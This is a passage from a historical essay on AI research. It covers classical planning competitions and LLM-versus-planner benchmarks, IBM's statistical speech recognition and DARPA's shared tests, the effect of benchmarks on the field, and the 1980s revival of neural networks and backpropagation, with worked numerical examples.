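| HSP | Heuristic search | 82 | 35.5 | 9 | 25.9 |
| STAN | Graphplan | 64 | 55.4 | 7 | 1.3 |
| IPP | Graphplan | 63 | 7.4 | 11 | 17.4 |
| BLACKBOX | Graphplan and logic solver | 63 | 1.5 | 8 | 2.5 |

HSP solved the most problems overall, but IPP beat it in the second round. The other three planners also had a harder task, since they searched for plans with the fewest time steps, while HSP accepted any plan. The result of the 2000 competition was clearer. Hoffmann and Nebel report in *The FF Planning System* that FF was the most successful automatic planner there.

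In *Reviving Partial Order Planning* (2001), XuanLong Nguyen and Subbarao Kambhampati called existing partial-order planners "extremely slow" and tried to make the older method competitive by giving UCPOP a heuristic that also ignored deletions. The resulting planner, RePOP, could produce plans of up to 70 actions in two domains, far longer than any earlier partial-order planner had managed. It beat Graphplan on problems where many steps could happen in any order. But it performed worse than a planner that searched through states, and it did badly on problems where every step had to follow the last.

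### Why partial-order planning lost

Researchers left partial-order planning because other planners solved more problems in less time. The theoretical explanation came much later, in 2021, when Pascal Bercher proved that a heuristic for partial plans can be fast only if it ignores part of what the plan records, such as its causal links or its freedom of order. Computing a heuristic that uses all of this information is NP-hard, even when future actions delete nothing. A state-based planner can use everything in its current state and still compute the estimate quickly. Howsam and colleagues combine Bercher's result with their own on the growth of partial plans. A fully informed heuristic has to solve a hard problem on an ever larger plan, so each estimate tends to take longer to compute as the search approaches the goal.

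Experiments fit this account. Bylander's own partial-order heuristic of 1997 used nearly all the information in the plan. In some domains it examined orders of magnitude fewer partial plans than UCPOP but took longer. HSP gained its advantage much as Harpy did over Hearsay-II, by considering more possibilities but spending much less time on each.

Partial-order planning may still work, because the theorem covers only heuristics that ignore deletions. Howsam and colleagues point out that researchers have barely tried other kinds, and that the software and hardware for Bylander's method are now about 180 times as fast as in 2001. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that the field gave up too early, but nobody has yet built a planner that would prove it.

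The case supports engineering selection, though theory contributed more to the winning planners than it had to Harpy. Ignoring deletions is a mathematical simplification, and the shortest plan that ignores them is provably never longer than the shortest real plan. HSP gave up that guarantee for speed, and Bonet and Geffner admit that many of its design choices were ad hoc and made with the contest in mind. The STRIPS description of actions remained in use through all these changes because every new method could work with it. It also made the winning heuristic possible, since a program can ignore deletions only if the description lists them separately.

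### Where planners are used

Partial-order planning lasted longest in problems with deadlines and actions that overlap in time. Nguyen and Kambhampati note that NASA used partial-order methods as the basis for the planner in its Remote Agent experiment, which controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for a few days in 1999. The entry on *VHPOP* in a report on the 2002 planning competition describes partial-order planning as unfashionable but "far from defunct", because it handles time constraints so well. Planners that deal with time still use its structures.

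State-based planners have had a wider range of uses. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) lists logistics, scheduling, robotics, and checking hardware and software designs. *SAP Speaks PDDL* describes a business-process planner that uses FF's heuristic unchanged. In the 2005 computer game *F.E.A.R.*, a simplified STRIPS-style planner chose enemy soldiers' actions.

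### Planners against language models

Until recently, language models were poor at this kind of planning. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine of them with Fast Downward, a standard heuristic-search planner, and found that even the best did not plan robustly. Results soon improved. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. Each planner had 30 minutes on one processor core. The language models worked without tools, and a separate program checked their plans. In a second test, random strings replaced all the meaningful names, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner.

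| System | Type | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | Planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Newer models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what language models can do now. Results also varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. Using whichever of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the three planners turned out to be best in each domain would have solved 282 problems.

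Gemini solved only slightly fewer problems with random names, which suggests that it was doing more than recalling familiar puzzles. It recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, but on the four it never recognised, it still solved only seven fewer problems in total. Weaker models depend more on the words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports that renaming the terms in small blocks problems, without changing the problems themselves, cut a language model's success rate from 67.5% to 40%.

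The planners typically solve a problem within seconds on a single core, while the language models need clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy. Corrêa and colleagues add that planners keep a decisive advantage when the user needs the shortest plan, because no language model working alone can guarantee one.

### Language models that write heuristics

Some researchers now use language models to improve planners instead. Gestrin and Seipp had language models repeatedly rewrite a heuristic, keeping the versions that worked best. The best version, a variant of FF's heuristic, solved 368 of 720 test problems, compared with 352 for the strongest heuristic designed by people, HSP's additive estimate. The models had evidently memorised FF, since this run started from a heuristic that gave almost no guidance. After about 30 years, the best general heuristics in this test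 still ignored deletions.

In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) worked on finding shortest plans, using heuristics that must never overestimate the distance to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic for each domain and a proof that it never overestimates, and a small trusted program checked the proof. In the lift domain, the heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (getting in and getting out), one for each passenger in the lift, and one for each other floor where the lift must stop. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 5, and another is in the lift, also going to floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, which is the true number of actions.

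LeanPlan uses a language model to analyze each new domain, then solves problems in that domain without calling the model again. It solved 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the leading planner for finding shortest plans. On three domains that had never been public, and so could not have been in the model's training data, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 problems and Scorpion solved 51. The comparison isn't quite even, because Scorpion handles any domain without preparation.

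## Statistical speech recognition and the rise of benchmarks, 1972 to 2000

Speech researchers began running shared tests in 1987, eleven years before planning researchers held their first competition. That year DARPA (ARPA's new name) arranged for two laboratories to try their systems on the same recordings and count the words each got wrong. The winning system used a statistical method, the hidden Markov model, which became dominant in the field within a few years. The method owed little to any theory of how people hear. A group at IBM had been developing it since 1972, outside the programme that produced Hearsay-II and Harpy.

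### IBM's group

According to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, IBM became interested in speech recognition because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everyone and its customers would stop buying new ones. Speech recognition would need a lot of computing power, so in 1971 a task force recommended setting up a research group. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist at Cornell University, came for a summer job in 1972 and was running the group by the end of the summer. Only four of its members knew anything about speech. IBM lent the group three linguists, who later went back to their old department.

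In *Divination Engines* (2026), Xiaochang Li, a communication scholar at Stanford, places statistical speech recognition in a longer history of attempts to predict language. Li starts with the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who studied chains of events in which each depends on the one before, and who tested his theory in 1913 on the sequence of letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where Li worked on the project from 2017 to 2019, describes how IBM's group turned speech recognition away from simulating a reasoning listener and adopted the motto "There's no data like more data."

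In the 1970s, statistical systems had little computer-readable text to learn from. Green (2026), reviewing the book, quotes Li's argument that IBM's methods "were adopted before there was the data to implement them" and then increased the demand for data. Li and Jelinek agree about the commercial motive, which explains why IBM was willing to try a method that needed so much computing, but not why the method worked.

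### Choosing the most probable words

IBM's group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel, the standard problem of information theory. The program receives a sound A and looks for the word sequence W that is most probable given that sound. By Bayes' rule,

P(W given A) = P(W) × P(A given W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and pick the W with the largest value of P(W) × P(A given W). The *language model* supplies P(W), the probability that someone would say those words. The *acoustic model* supplies P(A given W), the probability that those words would produce this sound.

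Suppose "till Bob" fits a recording slightly better than "tell Bob", with acoustic probabilities of 0.006 and 0.004. But people say "tell Bob" three times as often, so its probability as a phrase is 0.0003, compared with 0.0001 for "till Bob". The program multiplies the two probabilities for each phrase, which gives 0.0000006 for "till Bob" and 0.0000012 for "tell Bob", and chooses "tell Bob".

The group began with an artificial grammar that generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Around 1978 it moved on to IBM's office correspondence, with a 5,000-word vocabulary, and needed a model of real English. One of the linguists, Stan Petrick, had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group instead predicted each word from the two words before it, using counts of three-word sequences, or *trigrams*.

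Many valid trigrams never occur in the training text, and giving them a probability of zero would make the program reject them regardless of the audio. The group therefore used a weighted average of the trigram, word-pair and single-word frequencies. Suppose "tell Bob something" never occurs, but "something" follows "Bob" 1% of the time and makes up 0.2% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated probability of "something" after "tell Bob" is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0032.

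Jelinek and his colleagues did not think trigrams described English well. They were "sure" that a grammatical approach would do better, and in 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to parse a large collection of sentences by hand. But adding parts of speech to the language model did not help. Models built with decision trees helped, but not enough to justify the extra complexity, so the group kept trigrams.

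### A hidden Markov model with two states

IBM's program turned each hundredth of a second of sound into one of 200 symbols. Its acoustic model described a word as a chain of *states*, which corresponded roughly to the word's successive sounds. Each state produced symbols with certain probabilities, then either repeated or gave way to the next. The states were hidden because the program received only the symbols.

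A toy version can distinguish "say" from "ace". Both words contain a hiss and a vowel, in opposite orders. The hiss state produces a noisy symbol with probability 0.8 and a tonal one with probability 0.2. The vowel state produces a noisy symbol with probability 0.1 and a tonal one with probability 0.9. In either word, the first state repeats with probability 0.6 and changes to the second with probability 0.4. The second state then lasts until the end. The program receives three symbols: noisy, noisy, tonal.

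| Word | Hidden states | Probability of the states | Probability of the symbols | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say | hiss, hiss, vowel | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.138 |
| say | hiss, vowel, vowel | 0.4 × 1 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.029 |
| ace | vowel, vowel, hiss | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| ace | vowel, hiss, hiss | 0.4 × 1 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.0064 |

Adding the products for each word gives 0.167 for "say" and 0.007 for "ace", so "say" explains the sound about 24 times better.

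Training adjusts the probabilities to fit recordings of known words. If the speaker said "say", the first path accounts for 0.138 / 0.167, or 83%, of the total. On average, the hiss state repeated 0.83 times and moved to the next state once. Its estimated chance of repeating therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.83 / 1.83, or 0.45. The program re-estimates all its probabilities this way from many recordings, then starts again with the new values. Nobody has to mark where the hiss ends, whereas people had labelled each speaker's speech by hand for Harpy and Hearsay-II. IBM still needed a dictionary of pronunciations to put the states in order.

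Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces hidden Markov models to government-sponsored research on cryptography in the 1960s.

### Dragon and Harpy

Harpy, which won the 1976 contest, took its network from Dragon, James Baker's early statistical system based on hidden Markov models, and used a search closely related to Dragon's. Harpy's search added up scores along a path, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities if each score is the negative logarithm of a probability.

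Jelinek's ranking of Dragon above Harpy and every other system in ARPA's programme is doubtful, because Dragon has no score in the final tests of 1976 and he was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier. He also illustrates the programme with questions from a DARPA naval task of the 1980s, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" IBM later hired Baker and his wife Janet, also a speech researcher, and the couple later founded Dragon Systems.

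IBM attended ARPA's meetings but did not compete. It objected to ARPA's measure of a grammar's difficulty, which was the average number of words allowed at each point. Suppose a grammar allows 2 words at one point and 32 at the next, all equally likely. The average is 17, but the program makes one choice worth 1 bit of information and another worth 5 bits. That is an average of 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2³ = 8 equally likely words each time. Jelinek's group called this equivalent number of words *perplexity*, and it became the standard measure. A few points with very many options can raise ARPA's average and make a grammar look harder than it is, so the averages published in 1976 are a rough guide at best.

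### DARPA's shared tests

Speech recognition had a poor reputation among American funders. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, compared its appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits the revival of funding in the mid-1980s to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager who insisted on evaluation. Church thinks that no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time. An abstract for a 2011 talk at the AAAS, the American scientific society, describes the evaluations as originally a precaution against fraud.

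Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) gives some of the credit to Allen Sears, another DARPA manager. In 1985 Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed a competition on recordings that the entrants had not heard. The winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. By the same account, Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. But the proceedings of a DARPA workshop that March, *Speech Recognition* (1987), name Sears as the programme's manager, so Wayne's exact part in the first contest is uncertain. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards wrote the procedures.

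In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA for a large public collection of American text and speech, and Wayne got the job of creating an organisation to hold it. That organisation, the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, gave training data to laboratories that lacked IBM's resources.

For the first test, Texas Instruments recorded people reading questions about ships, a task called *Resource Management*. Carnegie-Mellon and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) received part of the recordings for developing their systems. The Bureau sent them the test material only in the last week of February 1987, about a month before the workshop.

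Carnegie-Mellon's entry, from Raj Reddy's group, combined ideas from the university's two earlier systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II. It used a modified version of Harpy's beam search, and its designers, like Hearsay-II's, believed that finding words accurately required several sources of knowledge. It had more than 150 hand-written pronunciation rules. One allowed the "i" in "Columbia" to shorten to a "y" sound, which removed a syllable. BBN entered a hidden Markov model.

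BBN's system won narrowly, which Koch and Peterson say surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined the following year, and hidden Markov models beat the rule-based systems decisively. John Makhoul of BBN told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering", mainly because computers had been too slow and digital recordings too scarce to train it properly.

### Word error rate

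The tests scored systems by *word error rate*. A program lines up the recognised words with the spoken ones in the way that needs the fewest corrections, then counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

| Spoken | how | many | ships | were | in | Galveston | – | May | third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
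| Recognised | how | many | chips | were | – | Galveston | on | May | third |
| Error | | | S | | D | | I | | |

The speaker said eight words and the system made three errors, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough extra words.

All three errors count equally, although only "chips" is likely to confuse anyone. Losing "in" would probably not have counted under the 1976 contest's measure of semantic error. Word error rate is easier to apply because the testers need only a transcript and don't have to agree about meaning. But a system that works out what the speaker wants gets no credit for it unless it also gets more words right.

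### How far error fell

Carnegie-Mellon soon changed methods. Kai-Fu Lee, a doctoral student of Reddy's, built a recogniser called Sphinx from hidden Markov models. In 1988 it got about 6% of words wrong on Resource Management for speakers it had not been trained on. By the mid-1990s the best systems had an error rate of 3.6%. DARPA kept moving to harder material, and *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* charts the tests from 1988 on, from Resource Management's read questions through newspaper articles and telephone conversations to broadcasts.

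| Task | Speech | Best systems, mid-1990s | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read questions, 1,000-word vocabulary | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| North American Business News | Read newspaper text, unlimited vocabulary | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 43% | 4% |

By 2000 the best system had reduced the error rate on telephone conversations to about 25%, measured on a newer set of calls. Systems had therefore improved on each kind of speech, but people were still far better, and a low error rate on one task was a poor predictor of the error rate on another.

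Recognisers built on hand-written rules dropped out of the competition, as did those that compared a sound with stored templates of each word. In *Statistical Methods*, Ney (2009) listed lessons from thirty years of speech recognition and called the contribution of phonetics and linguistics "small". Some of that knowledge survived in the statistical systems. IBM's group, for example, modelled each speech sound separately for each pair of neighbouring sounds, which captured the same effect as Harpy's hand-written junction rules.

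### A theory that failed to stop the winner

Researchers did have a theoretical argument in this case, but it was against the method that won. IBM's rule depends on the probability of a sentence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky called an "entirely useless" notion in 1969. Ney (2012) quotes him in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* and says that most experts in language processing and AI agreed.

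Speech researchers could ignore the objection because they were dealing with sound, which engineers regarded as their own subject. Li calls this the "alibi of acoustics". The alibi no longer applied when IBM's group turned to translation in 1987. The group used the same formula, with a French sentence in place of the sound, and learned its probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. None of its members spoke French when they started. An anonymous reviewer rejected the group's first paper in 1988, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science." Statistical methods took over machine translation too within about a decade.

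The perceptron's critics had proved theorems, whereas Chomsky argued about what a science of language should study. A recogniser can make good use of sentence probabilities without being such a science. After the statistical design scored better, engineers adopted it even though most theorists thought it mistaken, as engineering selection predicts. The case doesn't show that engineers would ignore a proof.

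### Koch and Peterson's three eras

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson studied how AI research came to concentrate on a single approach. They interviewed 45 people, including managers at DARPA and the standards agency, researchers who had introduced statistical methods at Bell Laboratories and BBN, and critics of current AI. They also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for words associated with five approaches, and estimated how the rate of publication on each approach changed.

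Their first era, symbolic AI, runs from the mid-1950s to 1987. Researchers had generous grants, few obligations and no agreed way to settle arguments. In the second era, from 1987 to 2011, DARPA chose the tasks, broke them into measurable pieces and paid for higher scores. Other fields copied the practice. Bell Laboratories turned a government collection of handwritten digits into a public test for computer vision, and conferences began to host contests without DARPA's involvement. Eventually, a paper usually needed a leading score to get into a major machine-learning conference.

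The third era, from 2012 to 2021, began when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Publications on deep learning (training networks with many layers) rose sharply from 2013, while the number on other methods stayed flat. Technology companies replaced government as the main sponsors of research. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least 20 billion dollars on AI research, while the US government spent just over 6 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the "path of least resistance", because it was sure to bring some improvement.

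Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks reduced the field's many values to one, predictive accuracy. The safest way to improve a score was to make a small change to the leading system. They call the outcome a "monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single, very productive crop. They see it as a gain as well as a loss, because they think it brought AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence than free exploration had.

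Their own evidence suggests that benchmarks alone did not narrow the field. During 25 years of shared tests, decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular at some point, and each had different strengths. Theorists of the period cared about how much data and computing a method needed, and about keeping models simple. The field narrowed after 2012, when deep learning gained far more than other methods from graphics chips and large datasets. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the study, puts more weight on the interaction between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks favoured deep learning, and because deep networks were so hard to understand, researchers had few other ways to judge them.

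Koch and Peterson's history is weaker on the years before 1987. Its count of papers begins in 1993, so it can't show statistical methods replacing symbolic ones. It also describes early AI as relying on hype instead of measured progress, which is true of much of the field, but ARPA set numerical targets for speech recognition in 1971 and published scores in 1976.

### Disputes that the scores settled

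The ways of judging research that benchmarks replaced had serious faults. A history of DARPA's work in the 1980s, quoted by Koch and Peterson, describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the research they funded. Grant-holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of the managers, who judged projects partly by the speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky disagreed for decades about whether intelligence rested on logic, and neither had a test that the other would accept. Researchers working on blackboard systems still had no accepted measure of performance in 1987, the year that speech researchers got one.

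Two rounds of testing answered a question about speech that linguists and engineers had argued over since the 1960s. Researchers could no longer make up for a weak system with a confident presentation. Because teams had to share their methods, the losers could also adopt the winning design, as Carnegie-Mellon did. Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman later credited DARPA's measurable goals for the field's advances, but according to Interactive AI Magazine they also listed steady funding, larger collections of data and faster computers. Wayne was not a neutral judge, since he had run the programme, but he and Liberman did not give the benchmarks all the credit.

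Li is more sceptical, arguing that statistical systems had the advantage less because they worked best than because they were "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". This seems wrong for the contests of 1987 and 1988, because counting wrong words is equally easy whether rules or probabilities produced them. Her argument is more convincing about how the two kinds of system improved. A laboratory could retrain a statistical system on new recordings automatically, while a rule-based system needed people to find each fault and write a correction. Frequent testing therefore helped statistical systems more, much as test runs that needed little computing time had helped Harpy.

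Shared scores sometimes favour symbolic methods over statistical ones. The planning competitions that began in 1998 scored programs on speed and the number of problems solved, and the winners were symbolic programs whose steps a person can follow.

### Qualities without a score

According to Koch and Peterson, researchers came to value accuracy over explainability, simplicity, agreement with theory, and efficient use of data and computing. Data efficiency shows most clearly how this happened. Early machine-learning papers often included a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method reaches 90% accuracy with 1,000 examples and 92% with a million, while another reaches 70% and 95%. A benchmark table would show only that the second method achieved the higher final accuracy, whereas a learning curve would also show that the first is much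 better when data is scarce. Benchmark tables largely replaced learning curves, and researchers then had less reason to work on methods that learn from few examples.

Explainability declined in stages. A phonetician could read Carnegie-Mellon's rule about "Columbia" and say whether it was true of English. An engineer can still look up the probabilities that led a statistical recogniser to output "tell Bob" rather than "till Bob", but those probabilities don't explain why people speak that way. Deep networks are harder to inspect than either. Koch and Peterson's most striking example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which won a biology benchmark contest by predicting the shapes of proteins but left biologists no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

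Engineers also stopped valuing resemblance to a human listener. Newell had treated Harpy as both a winning system and a theory of the mind. IBM's trigram models needed far more words than any child hears, and nobody in the group proposed them as a theory of the mind. Benchmarks that scored only word recognition also gave no credit for understanding language. Deshmukh and Ganapathiraju report that the main concern at DARPA's 1998 broadcast-news workshop was finding a better measure than word error rate, because interest was shifting back to understanding.

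Funders could have rewarded more than accuracy, as ARPA had in 1971 with its targets for speed and number of speakers. Explainability was harder to include because laboratories could agree on how many words a recogniser got wrong but had no comparable way to agree on how well a person understood it.

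## Connectionism revived, dropped and rebuilt for graphics chips, 1982 to 2026

Psychologists led the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. They wanted a model of thought that coped with errors and missing information better than symbolic programs did, and for some years many engineers shared their enthusiasm. By about 2000 most engineers had moved to other statistical methods, which performed about as well and were easier to use. They returned to neural networks after 2012, once graphics chips had made large ones practical to train, and have since replaced one network design with another.

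### The San Diego group

In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson, who had both worked on networks through the 1970s, organised a small meeting near San Diego. Anderson told Olazaran that researchers "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it." In 1981 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group at the University of California, San Diego. Their approach, *connectionism*, models thought as the activity of networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned.

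Several members came from symbolic cognitive science. Donald Norman had argued in the 1970s that human memory must tolerate damage, ambiguity and false information. Critics had dismissed this as speculation because nobody could build such a system, but neural networks later gave him one. Physicists joined after John Hopfield showed in 1982 how a network could store memories as stable patterns of activity. Liu finds the same design in a 1960 paper by Rosenblatt.

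The group's first well-known model did not learn. *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) describes a network with units for visual features, letters and words. Units excite those they fit with and inhibit those they conflict with. Suppose a reader sees WOR followed by a smudged letter that could be K or R. The three clear letters activate the unit for WORK, which sends activation back to K. No word supports R, so K becomes more active than R.

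The model contained no spelling rules, yet it reproduced the finding that people see letters more accurately in word-like strings than in random ones. Both the model and people showed as large an advantage for letters in SLNT as in SLET, which a rule about legal English spellings would not predict. But McClelland later acknowledged that the model had failed to fit data that simpler probabilistic models fit easily.

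### One step of backpropagation

The engineers of the 1960s had given up because they could not train more than one layer. A trainer knows the correct output but not what the *hidden* units, those between input and output, should do. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) gave a general method, backpropagation, that calculates this from the hidden units' connections.

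An example network has one input, two hidden units A and B, and one output unit. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total *x* and outputs *y* = 1/(1 + e^−x), a smooth curve from 0 to 1 with slope *y*(1 − *y*). The error is half the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs.

The weights from the input to A and B both start at 0. The weight from A to the output unit is 2, and the weight from B is −2. The input is 1 and the correct output is 1. In the forward pass, A and B each output 0.5, so the output unit's total is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 and its output is 0.5, which is too low. The backward pass then calculates how the error would change with each quantity.

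| Error's rate of change with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The output unit's total | (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.5 | −0.125 |
| The weight from A, or from B, to the output | −0.125 × 0.5 | −0.0625 |
| A's total | −0.125 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | −0.0625 |
| B's total | −0.125 × (−2) × 0.5 × 0.5 | +0.0625 |

Because the input is 1, the last two results also apply to the weights leading into A and B. Each weight moves in the direction opposite to its rate of change. With a step size of 8, chosen to make the effect visible, the weight into A rises to 0.5 and the weight into B falls to −0.5. The two output weights become 2.5 and −1.5. On the same input, the network now outputs 0.73. The trainer supplied only the correct output, and the signs of the connections determined that A should become more active and B less.

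The backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In a network with a million weights, testing the effect of each weight separately would take a million forward passes.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained one network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Given "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name Colin's aunts. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. One hidden unit came to represent nationality, another the person's generation and a third the branch of the family, although the input identified each person only by a separate unit.

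Backpropagation is not guaranteed to find the best weights, because it can get stuck where every small change makes the error worse. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported in 1986 that this happened very rarely, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They also wrote that the method was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

### The elegant method that lost

Hinton had preferred another design, the *Boltzmann machine*, which he developed with Terrence Sejnowski and others. Its units switch on and off at random, but a unit is more likely to be on when its two-way connections to other active units favour it. To train the machine, the researcher fixes some units to match an example and measures how often each pair is on together, then lets the whole network run freely and measures again. If two units are on together 60% of the time with the examples and 45%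 without, their connection grows stronger in proportion to the difference, 0.15. The rule has a clear probabilistic meaning, but learning is slow because the network must settle many times before each measurement.

In interviews that Liu quotes, Hinton recalled arguing that backpropagation would not work, partly because it would get stuck. When he tried it, he gave a network eight patterns to pass through three hidden units and expected to find the eight possible on-off codes. The weights looked wrong, so he thought the method had failed until he saw that the error was zero. The PDP group added a late chapter on backpropagation to the two books it published in 1986. Hinton still found Boltzmann machines more intellectually satisfying, but by 1987 backpropagation was the most popular way to train networks with several layers.

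### The past tense

The most disputed connectionist model used neither method. English-speaking children often say "came" at first, then "comed" or "camed", and later "came" again. Many psychologists took the errors as evidence that children had learned the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a network that made similar errors without containing the rule.

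The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with 211,600 connections in a single trained layer. Each unit stood for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain kind. Rumelhart and McClelland adjusted the connections with Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. They first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times each. Then they added 410 more, of which 334 were regular, and went through the whole set 190 times. After the new verbs were added, the network began to regularise irregular verbs it had already learned, because most of the examples now took -ed, but it recovered with more training.

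They then tested it on 86 new verbs, and it got over 90% of the sound features right. It produced "wept" and "clung", along with "weeped" and "clinged". For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, it produced only the correct form, and for 12 it produced both the correct form and a wrong one. It produced only wrong forms for six and no clear output for another six, including "jump".

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, judged the network seriously wrong on 20 of the 72 verbs, or 28%. For at least eight of these, the network had also produced the correct form, so the two sides disagreed partly about how to score a correct answer given alongside a bizarre one. For "mail", it produced both "mailed" and "membled". Pinker and Prince pointed out that no adult hesitates between those. Rumelhart and McClelland had compared their network with young children, who in one experiment gave the regular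 past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time.

The criticism of the learning curve was more damaging. The network's errors began exactly when its trainers raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. Pinker and Prince examined records of four children's speech and found that about half of the verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors started. They also sketched a set of competing rules that grew stronger with each example and showed that it would make the same kind of error, so the errors were not evidence for networks over rules.

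Some other faults were specific to this network rather than to connectionism. During the 1990s a symbolic learning program outperformed the existing networks on unseen verbs, and a redesigned network then outperformed the program. McClelland and Patterson argued that children acquire the regular past tense gradually, as a network does, whereas a rule should appear suddenly. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had "won", but concluded that language researchers had absorbed the model's main ideas, especially its emphasis on the statistics of what a learner hears.

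### A network that remembers

The past-tense network received a whole word at once. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) gave a network a memory by feeding the activity of its hidden units back in with the next input. He trained this *recurrent* network on sequences of letters and words to predict what came next. In one simulation the letters formed the syllables "ba", "dii" and "guuu". A network can't predict which syllable will start next, but it can learn that two i's follow every d. With words, the patterns in the hidden units came to group nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, although nobody had labelled the words.

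*Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, showed that a simple recurrent network could learn to recognise the strings of a small artificial grammar perfectly. Its hidden units carried information about the whole path through the string so far, whereas IBM's trigrams used only the previous two words.

Swarthmore College's course outline *Ideas from Elman's Finding Structure in Time (1990)* describes three repeating patterns of finger taps that people find unequally hard to reproduce. A recurrent network needed 250, 1,500 and 30,000 exposures to learn them. A psychologist can treat these differences as a prediction of how hard people will find each pattern, but an engineer would mainly see it as a drawback that the network needed 30,000 exposures to learn a pattern of ten taps.

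### From boom to disfavour

Engineers and physicists quickly outnumbered the psychologists. Olazaran cites a study of publications that counted about 200 researchers in the field in 1986 and 1,200 in 1988. In a 1990 survey, 34% of researchers came from electrical engineering, 19% from physical science and only 5% from psychology and cognitive science. When Bernard Widrow attended a meeting in Utah in 1986, nobody recognised him until a speaker mentioned his 1960s work and he put up his hand.

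DARPA's interest in neural networks cooled quickly. A study that Widrow directed led to a proposal for 390 million dollars over eight years, and the programme's manager called the technology more important than the atom bomb. But the agency approved only 33 million dollars over 28 months, partly to compare neural networks with conventional methods. Its deputy director of research admitted that theory was "not good enough" to show that large networks would succeed where small ones had shown promise, so DARPA decided to test this by experiment.

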